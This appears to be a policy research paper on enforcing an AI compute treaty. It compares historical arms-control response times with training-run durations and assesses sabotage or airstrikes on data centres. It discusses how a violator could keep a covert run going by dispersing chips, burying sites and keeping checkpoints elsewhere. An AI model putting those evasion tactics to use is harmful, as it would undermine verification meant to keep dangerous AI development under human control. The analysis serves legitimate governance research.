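Suppose a state gains G by cheating, is caught with probability p, and, if caught, suffers a penalty L beyond any loss of that gain. If other states respond only by restoring the old balance, L is zero and the cheating state risks nothing. If they respond before a forbidden training run ends and the chance of detection is 90%, any penalty above a ninth of G gives cheating a negative expected return. If they respond after the run ends, the cheating state keeps the model even when caught, and its expected return is G − p × L. The penalty must then exceed about 1.1 times G, which is ten times the penalty needed when the response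 comes in time.

### From evidence to effect

Response time, R, covers several stages. Officials assess what the evidence means and how serious the violation is. Their government accuses the violator, often privately at first, and seeks agreement from its allies or the other parties to the treaty. Leaders decide what to do, carry out the decision and wait for it to take effect. If each stage begins only when the previous one ends, R is the sum of their durations.

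Historical records seldom show when a government first had evidence it was willing to act on, so the table gives the dates of both the discovery of each violation and the first formal finding. Counting from the finding gives a lower estimate of R. A "costly response" is one that withholds something the violator wants, such as trade, aid or a new treaty, or threatens the violator with force.

| Case | Start of violation | Discovery | First formal finding | First costly response | Outcome |
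|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar (Soviet Union) | decision in 1979, construction from 1981–82 | July 1983 | January 1984 | August 1988: US ties a new treaty to the radar's removal | Soviet promise to dismantle it, September 1989 |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975, when the treaty took effect | suspicion in 1979, defector's account in 1989 | January 1984 | none | Russian admission in 1992, with doubts remaining |
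| North Korea's plutonium | by 1992 | 1992 | April 1993 | June 1994: loss of IAEA aid; 2006: UN sanctions | freeze in 1994, collapse in 2002, nuclear test in 2006 |
| Iran, 2002–2015 | mid-1980s | August 2002 | September 2005 | December 2006: UN sanctions | agreed limits in 2013 and 2015 |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | mid-2000s | 2008 | July 2014 | December 2017: package of measures | treaty ended in August 2019, Russia kept the missile |
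| Syria's chemical weapons | August 2013 | same day | 30 August 2013 (US), 16 September (UN) | late August 2013: threat of US strikes | agreement to disarm in September 2013, later attacks |
| Iran, 2019–2025 | 2019 | 2019 | August 2025 | September 2025: return of UN sanctions | sanctions in force, enforcement disputed |

*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study of four long disputes, gives the dates for the radar and for the UN sanctions on North Korea. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) gives the earlier dates for North Korea, and the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) gives most of the dates for the missile. The rows on Soviet biological weapons, Iran before 2015 and Syria use the dates of public events, official reports and UN resolutions.

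Some of the dates are a matter of judgment. Western governments suspected a Soviet biological weapons programme after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned its scale only when a scientist defected ten years later. The Syrian row starts with the sarin attack near Damascus on 21 August 2013, although American officials had already concluded in June that Syria had used chemical weapons on a small scale. The last row leaves out the sanctions that the United States reimposed in 2018 and the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025.

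### A slow response: Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. But it allowed either side to test a missile of that range from a fixed land-based launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft.

Russia used this exception as cover, according to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a late 2018 briefing from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It fired the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Either kind of test could look legal on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a range the treaty prohibited.

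The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials identified worrying activity as early as 2008, though The Foreign Service Journal (2020) puts their awareness after 2010. They began telling members of Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it in July 2014. Counting from 2008, assessment and private talks took about six years. Russia carried out tests during those years and had finished its test programme by 2015.

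The public accusation gave no details of the missile or the evidence. Russia denied everything and kept asking how the United States had detected the violation. The United States had good reason not to answer, since Russia could have used the answer to hide later tests. In late 2017, the United States published the missile's Russian designation. Russia then admitted that the missile existed but said it had flown less than 480 km. By that time, Russia had been deploying the missile for about a year.

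The United States announced diplomatic, military and economic measures on 8 December 2017, more than three years after it publicly found that Russia had violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Winning firm allied support took another year. On 4 December 2018, NATO allies "strongly" backed the accusation, and the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply (RFE/RL, 2018). Russia refused, and the United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019. The treaty ended six months later, after the notice period it required.

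By then, Russia had fielded several battalions of the missile. The United States had not stopped the violation, though it was free to offset it by building similar missiles. Russia first deployed the missile less than ten years after first testing it, and the first costly response came a year after that deployment.

### A fast response: UN sanctions on Iran in 2025

When Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on the country. New sanctions normally need nine votes from the Council's 15 members and no veto from any of the five permanent ones, so Russia or China could have blocked their return. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, reversed this rule through a mechanism called snapback. If a party to the deal notifies the Council that Iran has seriously broken its commitments, the old sanctions return after 30 days unless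 the Council votes to keep them lifted. Britain, France and the United States can each veto that vote.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025 that they were seeking to restore UN sanctions on Iran (German Federal Foreign Office, *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers*, 2025). On 19 September, only four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted (Davenport, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, 2025). Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, which also failed (Nichols, *United Nations arms embargo, other sanctions reimposed on Iran*, 2025). Six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 came back into force on the evening of 27 September, New York time, 30 days after the notice.

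The three governments had taken far longer to start the process. In a policy paper, the UK government dates Iran's open breaches to 2019 and says more than 60 IAEA reports documented them. By May 2025, Iran had over 40 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. In a statement reproduced in Iran Watch's *The United States Welcomes the Initiation of Snapback* (2025), the American government says the Europeans could have acted at any point since 2019 but chose to try diplomacy first. They gave notice less than two months before their right to do so expired. The whole response took about six years, of which the procedure took only 30 days.

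The sanctions also didn't bring Iran back into compliance. Iran said it would suspend an arrangement it had made with the IAEA that month to restart cooperation on inspections. A fast response can therefore make the next violation harder to detect.

Enforcement stalled as well. By August 2026, a dispute over the sanctions had kept the Security Council from agreeing on committee leaders for eight months (Massoud, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, 2026). On 9 September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council for non-compliance (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to let UN experts keep monitoring the sanctions, which had received 11 votes in favour (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of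 Iran*, 2026). Snapback had protected the return of the sanctions from a veto, but enforcing them still depended on ordinary Council votes.

### Why some responses take longer

Iran broke its limits openly and IAEA inspectors measured the results, so establishing the facts did not take years. American analysts had to combine evidence from two sets of missile tests to show that Russia had broken the treaty.

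The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar was about its purpose. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outwards. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia. The treaty didn't restrict radars for tracking objects in space, and Soviet officials said they were building one of those. According to a Soviet note from December 1986, published by George Washington University, the radar did contradict the treaty. The American government called it "almost certainly" a violation in January 1984 and a definite one in February 1985, but members of Congress who visited in 1987 thought construction was at too early a stage to count as a violation. A state accused of hidden training could similarly say that its chips were only running finished models, and its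 accusers might be unable to disprove this from outside.

Governments can shorten this stage by sharing intelligence. According to a history published by the United Nations, the United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared buildings that North Korea had tried to disguise by planting trees. The IAEA's head demanded a special inspection in February 1993, North Korea refused, and on 1 April, less than a year after inspections began, the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance. But more evidence doesn't always help. Roberts points out that other states may find it more convenient to argue with the United States about its evidence than to join in punishing the violator.

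The need for agreement among states is another common cause of delay. Koch and colleagues conclude that treaties between two countries are generally easier to enforce than those with many parties. Their only case of successful enforcement, the Krasnoyarsk radar, was also the only purely bilateral one. America's allies doubted that the violation was serious, and Koch and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that those allies would have insisted for six years that the radar be removed.

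Powerful allies can also protect a violator. China kept the Security Council from considering whether North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was legal. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), which draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, says states have tended not to request challenge inspections when a great power supported the violator. With AI, the violator might itself be a great power with a veto on the Council.

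Response time also depends on whether states have settled their response beforehand. When the United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, it thought the Soviet Union was very unlikely to build an illegal early-warning radar, because the United States was almost certain to detect one. It had no response ready when it discovered such a radar. President Reagan asked the Defense Department for options in June 1985, almost two years after the discovery. In 1988, a Pentagon-led study of "appropriate and proportionate responses" was still unfinished, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

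American threats were also inconsistent. In March 1987, Reagan called compliance an essential condition for new arms agreements, but nine months later he signed the INF Treaty with the radar still standing. In August 1988, his government said it couldn't conclude a treaty on strategic weapons while the radar remained. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, agreed to dismantle the radar 13 months later, before that treaty was signed. Arms Control Wonk (2019), a blog on arms control, notes that he wanted and needed the treaty. By 1990, the United States had quietly relaxed its condition and asked only for reasonable progress on dismantling the radar. According to the Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990), that work was only beginning in May 1990, nearly seven years after the discovery. The two governments signed the treaty in 1991.

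### Compared with a training run

The first response that penalized the violator came 14 months after a formal finding for North Korea, 15 months for Iran in the 2000s, 3.4 years for the Russian missile and 4.6 years for the radar. The shortest of these delays is about 15 times as long as a 29-day training run and 1.5 times as long as a 289-day run.

For each of these delays, the table shows the largest hidden stock of H100s that would still be training when the response arrived, assuming 40% utilisation and a formal finding on the first day of the run. A larger stock would finish the run before the response.

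| Response time | Historical example | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 days | Syria, from attack to agreement | 1,200 chips | 120,000 chips |
| 30 days | Iran in 2025, from notice to sanctions | 970 | 97,000 |
| 14 months | North Korea, from finding to loss of aid | 67 | 6,700 |
| 15 months | Iran, from finding to UN sanctions | 64 | 6,400 |
| 3.4 years | Russian missile, from finding to package of measures | 23 | 2,300 |
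| 4.6 years | Krasnoyarsk radar, from finding to treaty condition | 17 | 1,700 |

If states responded as slowly as they did in the Krasnoyarsk dispute, they could stop a training run of 10^24 FLOP before it finished only if the violator had about 17 chips or fewer. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of roughly that size unmonitored. At the pace of snapback, states could stop the run on up to nearly 1,000 chips, but only if they detected it immediately.

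These figures make the historical responses look faster than they were, because they count the time until the violator was first penalized rather than the time until the violation ended. North Korea lost its IAEA aid in June 1994 but didn't freeze its reactor until the autumn. A state training a forbidden model could likewise continue training after sanctions began.

States could instead offset the violation by leaving the agreement and training their own models, but any notice period would then add to R. The INF Treaty required six months' notice, which is longer than six consecutive 29-day training runs.

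### How far the history applies

All seven cases are well-known disputes, and disputes often become well known because they drag on. If officials settle a suspected breach in a few weeks of private talks, they may leave little public record, so typical responses could be faster than those in the table. Koch and colleagues studied four cases, all involving violations. They acknowledge that critics might call this sample skewed, but reply that agreements nobody has violated are very rare.

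The study suggests that the most important factor may be how much each side has to gain or lose. In three of its four cases, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the other states cared about stopping it. Governments that believed a covert training run could lead to human extinction would have far more reason to hurry than those states did. But governments that doubted the danger might see only a technical breach, as many of America's allies did with the radar. High stakes would therefore speed up a joint response only if the governments involved already agreed on the danger.

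States may also have responded slowly because they had time. The treaty negotiators had restricted large radars partly because each took five to seven years to build, which they expected would give the other side plenty of warning. The Soviet Union never finished its radar at Krasnoyarsk, so the American response succeeded despite being slow.

North Korea is a better test because the danger grew during the dispute. For a year after the April 1993 finding, the Security Council did little more than call on North Korea to comply. In May 1994, North Korea hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its reactor, which destroyed evidence of past diversion and gave it material from which it could extract plutonium. Within weeks, the IAEA cut off its aid and former President Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang to negotiate. On 21 October, the United States and North Korea signed an agreement to freeze the programme.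 States moved much faster once the threat was urgent, but the agreement still came about five months after the fuel was unloaded, or about five times the length of a 29-day training run.

Syria agreed to disarm only 24 days after the attack, under the threat of American strikes. Removing the chemicals it declared took until 23 June 2014, 306 days after the attack. An AI project could comply much faster, since operators can switch off chips in minutes. But the American threat worked against a weak state fighting a civil war, and a similar threat against a nuclear power would be less credible.

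Urgency didn't speed up the use of snapback in the same way. Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021, which left it much less work to reach weapons grade, but the Europeans still waited more than four years to trigger it, partly because they hoped for a new deal and risked Iran restricting inspections further. States that discovered a covert training run would have similar reasons to delay, because accusing the violator could end the inspections they relied on to find its other sites.

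Diplomacy without a threat of force has a poor record in these disputes. Roberts wrote in 2001 that few states had returned to compliance without a change of regime. Koch and colleagues conclude from three of their four cases that the threat of military action may be the most effective inducement. The United States and its allies followed through with an invasion only in Iraq, which settled the question of compliance at enormous cost.

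## Stopping a detected run by sabotage or military strike

Other states can sabotage or bomb a project without the violator's consent or a United Nations vote, so they could act much faster than diplomats usually have. The best-known argument for relying on such attacks is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, so rivals would disable any project that came close to building it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that expects its rivals to wreck its project has less reason to start one.

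The paper is mainly about open rivalry between great powers, but the same threat could help enforce a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that wary rivals probably wouldn't accept a halt to AI development unless they could detect violations and stop them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that parties to such a halt be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In either case, the threat works only if other states can detect the project and disable it, and if its owner believes they will.

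### Seeing a rival's project

Hendrycks and his co-authors think states can already watch each other's leading AI projects. The data centres are so large and give off so much heat that a state couldn't easily put them underground, and most AI companies protect their secrets poorly.

Jason Ross Arnold disagrees in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He argues that chips and data centres are visible but are a poor guide to how close a project is to superintelligence. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because its developers had done more with less hardware. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might mistake this for a race to superintelligence, leading the United States to sabotage the project. They might also miss a new model design, in which case the United States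 would do nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. Hendrycks's main example of a red line, an activity that would trigger sabotage, is a large fleet of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI warns that such research might advance too fast for other states to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, this research would take months to years to produce superintelligence.

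A compute cap avoids part of this dispute because inspectors only have to show that a forbidden amount of training is under way, not how capable the model will be. MIRI recommends red lines that apply at this earlier stage, based on chip production or large concentrations of chips. But a cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed a low cap, and it would be harder to find than a frontier data centre because it is smaller and gives off less heat.

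### Disabling it

Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, which is hard to protect. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could go back to an earlier version. A physical attack would have to reach most of the chips, which might be in several places and belong to different organisations. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, players acting for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept making progress. Sabotage had not stopped AI development in any game the essay's author had seen, though he admits that the sample is small. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual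 sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that developers could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting a project against all these attacks would take enough time and effort to put it behind its rivals. They also intend MAIM only to delay dangerous projects for some years while states develop better verification. Their case is stronger under an agreement that tracks new chips, because a violator might be unable to replace the ones it lost.

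### Making the threat credible

Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments regard AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous. A state might also fear the consequences of attacking more than it fears its rival's AI. In 2018, the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders who expected this could ignore a Chinese threat to attack.

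A violator might also ignore a threat it believes. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) observes, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is attacked. It may as well carry on and hope the attack fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja recommend an "escalation ladder", a series of attacks that starts small and grows more severe. Each step would show that the attacker was serious and give the rival a chance to back down. A rival that carried on would reveal its intentions and have to divert resources into protecting itself. They add that a threat can deter without an exact red line, noting that the United States has never specified how large a cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response.

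Gradual escalation requires a project that lasts long enough for several steps. If states discover a 29-day run on day ten and wait a week after each attack to see whether the violator gives in, they will have time for three attacks before the run ends. Escalating gradually is more practical against a project that takes years.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates the probabilities in the argument for the case where China attacks American projects. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%, which he describes as the chance that the whole process slows AI by at least six months. But by his definitions,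 the first two steps are enough to cause that delay, and the chance of both is 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down.

### How long past attacks took

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. The table compares those attacks with three earlier ones, using dates from official statements and press accounts.

| Attack | Preparation | Execution | Lasting delay |
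|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | 7 months from Israeli cabinet approval | about 2 minutes of bombing | Iraq never rebuilt the reactor but began enriching uranium in secret |
| Dair Alzour reactor, Syria, 2007 | about 6 months from decisive evidence | one night | no known attempt to rebuild |
| Stuxnet, Iran, around 2010 | several years | months | estimates from very little to 2 years |
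| Nuclear sites, Iran, June 2025 | many years for the buried site at Fordow | 12 days, including 25 minutes for the American strikes | estimates from a few months to "many years" |

The attacks were quick, except for Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Gathering intelligence, planning and deciding took up most of R. In three of the four cases, the attackers had known about the target for years and could plan in advance. American officers, for example, had studied the plant at Fordow since 2009.

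The Syrian case is the closest to that of a hidden data centre, because Israel had to do most of its planning after the discovery. In March 2007, Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside the building. Israel asked the United States to bomb it, President George W. Bush declined in July, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September. A six-month response could stop a run of 10^24 FLOP only if the violator had fewer than about 160 H100s running at 40% utilisation, or fewer than about 16,000 for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Even states that had agreed beforehand to act couldn't plan an attack on a site until they had found it.

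Attacks worked best when they destroyed a single essential building. Neither Iraq nor Syria had a second reactor of the same kind, and neither replaced the one it lost. But Iraq put far more people and money into its secret enrichment programme after the 1981 raid on its Osirak reactor, and historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or hastened work on one. A state that loses a visible AI site might likewise put more effort into a hidden one.

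Stuxnet did less damage. According to MIRI, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Some American officials thought it had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Sceptics noted that Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising.

### The dispute over Iran's setback

Accounts differed on how much the 2025 strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme. Within days, an early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at only a few months, Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported for the Associated Press. The Times of Israel's *American strikes only set Iran’s nuclear program back by months* (2025) adds that, according to the assessment, Iran's uranium stocks had survived and some centrifuges were intact. President Trump insisted that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme.

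On 2 July, the Pentagon's spokesman estimated that the US strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by one to two years, "probably closer to two years" (Haboush, 2025, *US strikes degraded Iran’s nuclear program by one to two years*). The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that the American director of national intelligence said Iran would need "years" to rebuild its three main sites, that Israel's Atomic Energy Commission spoke of "many years", and that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again in a "matter of months". Israeli officials may have been less confident in private. They expected a delay of two years, according to a CNN report cited in Ynetnews' *Attacks on Iran set back nuclear program by a year or two*.

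Grossi estimated when Iran could resume some enrichment, while the American director estimated how long it would take to rebuild all three sites, so both could have been right. The uranium stocks matter because Iran had already done most of the work of enriching them. War broke out again in early 2026, before anyone could see how quickly Iran would recover if left alone.

States that bombed a data centre would face similar uncertainty. Satellite images might show a collapsed roof, but not how many chips had survived or whether the violator had moved some beforehand. The attackers could also lose their best source of information after the strikes, as happened when Iran suspended cooperation with IAEA inspectors in July 2025.

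### What an interruption does to a run

A training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to continue after a failure. Besides the weights, a checkpoint contains running averages that guide the next updates, so it is several times larger than the finished model. For a model with a trillion weights, it might take up 14 terabytes, which fits on a few drives. Like Iran's enriched uranium, a checkpoint preserves the work already done, but it can be copied and is much easier to move.

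How long an attack delays the run depends on what it destroys. Suppose the run would normally take T days and the attack comes on day s. The violator loses x days of work because it has to go back to an older checkpoint, can't train at all for B days, and then continues with a share f of its original chips. The run now ends on day

s + B + (T − s + x) / f.

The table applies this to a 289-day run on 10,000 H100s that other states attack on day 200.

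| What the violator loses | Run ends on day | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of work and an hour to restart | 289 | 2 hours |
| 30 days of work, because nobody noticed tampering for a month | 319 | 30 days |
| Power for 90 days | 379 | 90 days |
| Half the chips | 378 | 89 days |
| Nine-tenths of the chips | 1,090 | 2.2 years |
| All the chips, with an equal number of replacements after a year | 654 | 1 year |
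| All the chips and every checkpoint, with replacements after a year | 854 | 1.5 years |

If the attack destroys all the chips and the violator can't replace them, the run never finishes. The number of chips destroyed therefore matters more to the other states than the damage to the building.

If an attack destroys only some of the chips, its timing also matters, because the loss slows only the remaining training. Destroying half the chips on day 50 would delay the run by 239 days, while destroying them on day 280 would delay it by nine. If new methods kept halving the compute needed every eight months, a violator that could use them would make up for the loss of half its chips in that time.

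Cutting the power delays the run but doesn't remove the danger, because the violator might repair the supply or move its chips to another building. If moving took 90 days, other states would have those 90 days plus the last 89 days of training to find the chips again and respond.

Tampering with a model could cause a longer delay than the table shows. Delaney notes that a government might not trust a model for military work if it suspected that a rival had hidden malicious code in it. The rival might only need to claim that it had done so. The length of the delay would depend on how long the owner took to decide that the model was safe to use.

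### Attacks on data centres in 2026

In early March 2026, at the start of the war, Iranian drones hit several Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports damage to two in the United Arab Emirates and to a facility in Bahrain. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the drones damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that water from firefighting caused further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

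Six months later, on 15 September, Amazon said it couldn't restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, each a separate group of data centres. Its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. The company was working to replace the equipment and promised an update "in the coming months".

Most of Amazon's customers had recovered much sooner. Haranas explains that they restored backups or copied data they could still reach, then resumed work in other regions. Others lost their data for good. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* attributes this to keeping spare copies within a single region, which fails when an attack destroys several sites at once. A covert project with a checkpoint in another city would keep its progress through such an attack. But it would also need other working computers to resume training, as Amazon's customers had, and a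 violator that had put its whole hidden stock of computers in one place would have none.

These sites provided general cloud services, and the outage doesn't show how quickly a determined state could repair a data centre. The war may have slowed repairs, and Amazon had less reason to hurry once customers had moved. There may also have been a second attack. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports a claim the Revolutionary Guards made in July, but Haranas attributes the outage only to the drones in March.

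Other published figures also suggest months or years. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report based on more than 100 interviews, says that lead times for essential data centre infrastructure "are measured in years". That applies to new, highly secure sites at the largest scale. A violator with 1,000 surviving chips could install them in an ordinary building and resume training long before a company could rebuild a large campus.

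### Dispersed and buried sites

A violator that divides its chips among several sites may be able to continue training after losing one. Destroying one of eight equal sites on day 200 of the 289-day run would delay the run by about 13 days, and destroying one of 130 equal sites would delay it by less than a day. A single strike could make matters worse by warning the operators of the other sites to move their chips.

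Attackers could instead wait until they had located most of the network, but each chip they destroy delays the run less as it nears its end. For a short run, there may be no good time to attack.

A state could also protect a site by burying it. The United States attacked the Fordow enrichment plant, which lies deep inside a mountain, with some of its most specialised weapons, and it remained unclear how much damage they did. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are hard to put underground is about frontier projects, which may need hundreds of megawatts. A site with 1,000 to 10,000 H100s would need only one to ten megawatts, and a state with existing tunnels might be able to cool a site of that size. Attackers might then be able to cut off the site's power but not destroy its chips, which would limit them to the shorter delays in the table.

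### Mistakes and escalation

An attacker could be wrong about what is happening at a site. Inspectors can apologise and leave if they demanded access to a building by mistake, but states can't undo a strike that kills people. The risk of error is greatest for the shortest runs, which give states the least time to check their evidence.

The victim could also be wrong about who attacked it, or whether anyone had. Large training runs often fail without sabotage. Meta's Llama 3 run stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours. So an operator might mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault, or blame a rival for an accidental failure. Wildeford and Delaney add that advanced AI could imitate another country's methods in a cyberattack.

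Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the prospect of sabotage discourages a project no matter who the saboteur is. The damage to the project doesn't depend on who caused it, but a government that misidentifies the saboteur may retaliate against the wrong country. Anonymous sabotage also can't serve as a step on an escalation ladder, since a warning has little effect if the victim doesn't know who sent it.

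A state may also combine sabotage with theft. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might copy what it needed from a leading American company, secretly disrupt the company's work and let Chinese companies finish the project. Under an agreement, a state that broke into a violator's systems to stop a run could be similarly tempted to steal the partly trained model.

None of the states attacked in the four cases had nuclear weapons, and their responses varied. Syria didn't retaliate in 2007. In June 2025, a day after the American strikes, Iran fired 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar. The missiles killed nobody, and a ceasefire soon followed. In 2026, Iran hit commercial data centres in two other countries. A strike on a hidden site in China, Russia or the United States would be far more dangerous, and Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far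 avoided major direct conflict with each other. Arnold, in AI Frontiers, fears that each side might attack early because it expects the other to.

Delaney suggests that governments that favour MAIM should build data centres far from towns and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. That could work for declared sites, but a covert project would choose its location for secrecy. If it used a small cluster in an ordinary commercial district, attackers would have to either endanger civilians or let the run continue.

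Some researchers want to reduce the pressure to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, use "resilience" to mean making the AI industry better able to withstand attacks, so that a rival gains less from launching one. Under an agreement, the same protections could hinder enforcement. If a state hardened its declared data centres and then expelled the inspectors, other states would find it harder to stop the training by force.

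## How the time available shrinks during an agreement

An agreement can begin with enough time to stop a covert run and lose it later, even if the violator never gets another chip. Better algorithms keep shortening the run needed for a given model, while D + R stays the same unless states get faster at detecting and responding. If the run takes T₀ days when the agreement begins and this time halves every k months, it falls below D + R after

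k × log₂(T₀ / (D + R))

months.

Suppose a violator has 10,000 H100s and wants a model that would take 289 days to train when the agreement begins, and the compute needed halves every eight months. If other states need 180 days to detect the run and respond, a run started more than about 5.5 months into the agreement would finish before they could stop it. If they need 90 days, that point comes at 13.5 months, and if they need 30 days, it comes at about 26. Halving the time needed for detection and response always delays that point by the time the compute requirement takes to halve, so cutting it from 180 days to 90 gains eight months, as does cutting it from 60 to 30.

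The danger also grows before the deadline, because discovery depends partly on chance. If other states take a year on average to discover a cluster of this size and 60 days to respond, their chance of stopping the run is 47% if it begins when the agreement does, 21% if it begins eight months later and 3% if it begins sixteen months later.

The table shows how the dates change with the speed of algorithmic progress. The historical interval is the one Tadepalli cites. The last row uses the 50% annual growth that Rahman assumes under the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted.

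| Compute needed halves every | Basis | D + R of 180 days | D + R of 90 days | D + R of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | MIRI, weighted | 1.4 months | 3.4 months | 6.5 months |
| 4.5 months | fast end of the historical interval | 3.1 | 7.6 | 15 |
| 8 months | historical trend | 5.5 | 13.5 | 26 |
| 14.3 months | slow end of the historical interval | 9.8 | 24 | 47 |
| 20.5 months | Rahman's assumption under a treaty | 14 | 35 | 67 |

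Slower halving delays every date in proportion, but it doesn't help if the run is already shorter than D + R when the agreement begins.

An agreement might slow the halving by limiting compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* presents a model in which the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows half as fast if compute for training and experiments grows half as fast. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion, the halving time k would rise from 8 months to 16, and states with a D + R of 90 days would have 27 months instead of 13.5. But the model assumes that software alone will not drive a rapid acceleration, which the paper acknowledges is contestable.

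The dates would come sooner if the violator stole better methods or obtained new chips. Stealing methods a year ahead of the published ones would bring every date forward by 12 months, leaving those states with six weeks rather than 13.5 months. If the violator could instead replace its chips every year with the same number of the latest ones, its training time would halve about every 5.5 months, and the 13.5 months would shrink to about nine.

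### Tightening the limits

Barnett points out that as algorithms improve, states have to lower the cap and also worry about smaller and smaller clusters. Scher and Thiergart conclude that states must either monitor more and more compute over time or monitor a large amount from the start.

The same trend reduces the number of hidden chips that states can tolerate. If states need 90 days to detect and stop a run, and training the model takes 10^26 FLOP at first, they can stop a run on up to about 32,000 H100s. That number falls to 11,000 after one year, 4,000 after two and fewer than 200 after five. After a little over seven years it reaches 16, the size of cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. The later dates may be too early, because algorithms have improved more slowly for small runs. Barnett thinks governments could probably no longer control AI by controlling compute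 if progress continued until a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

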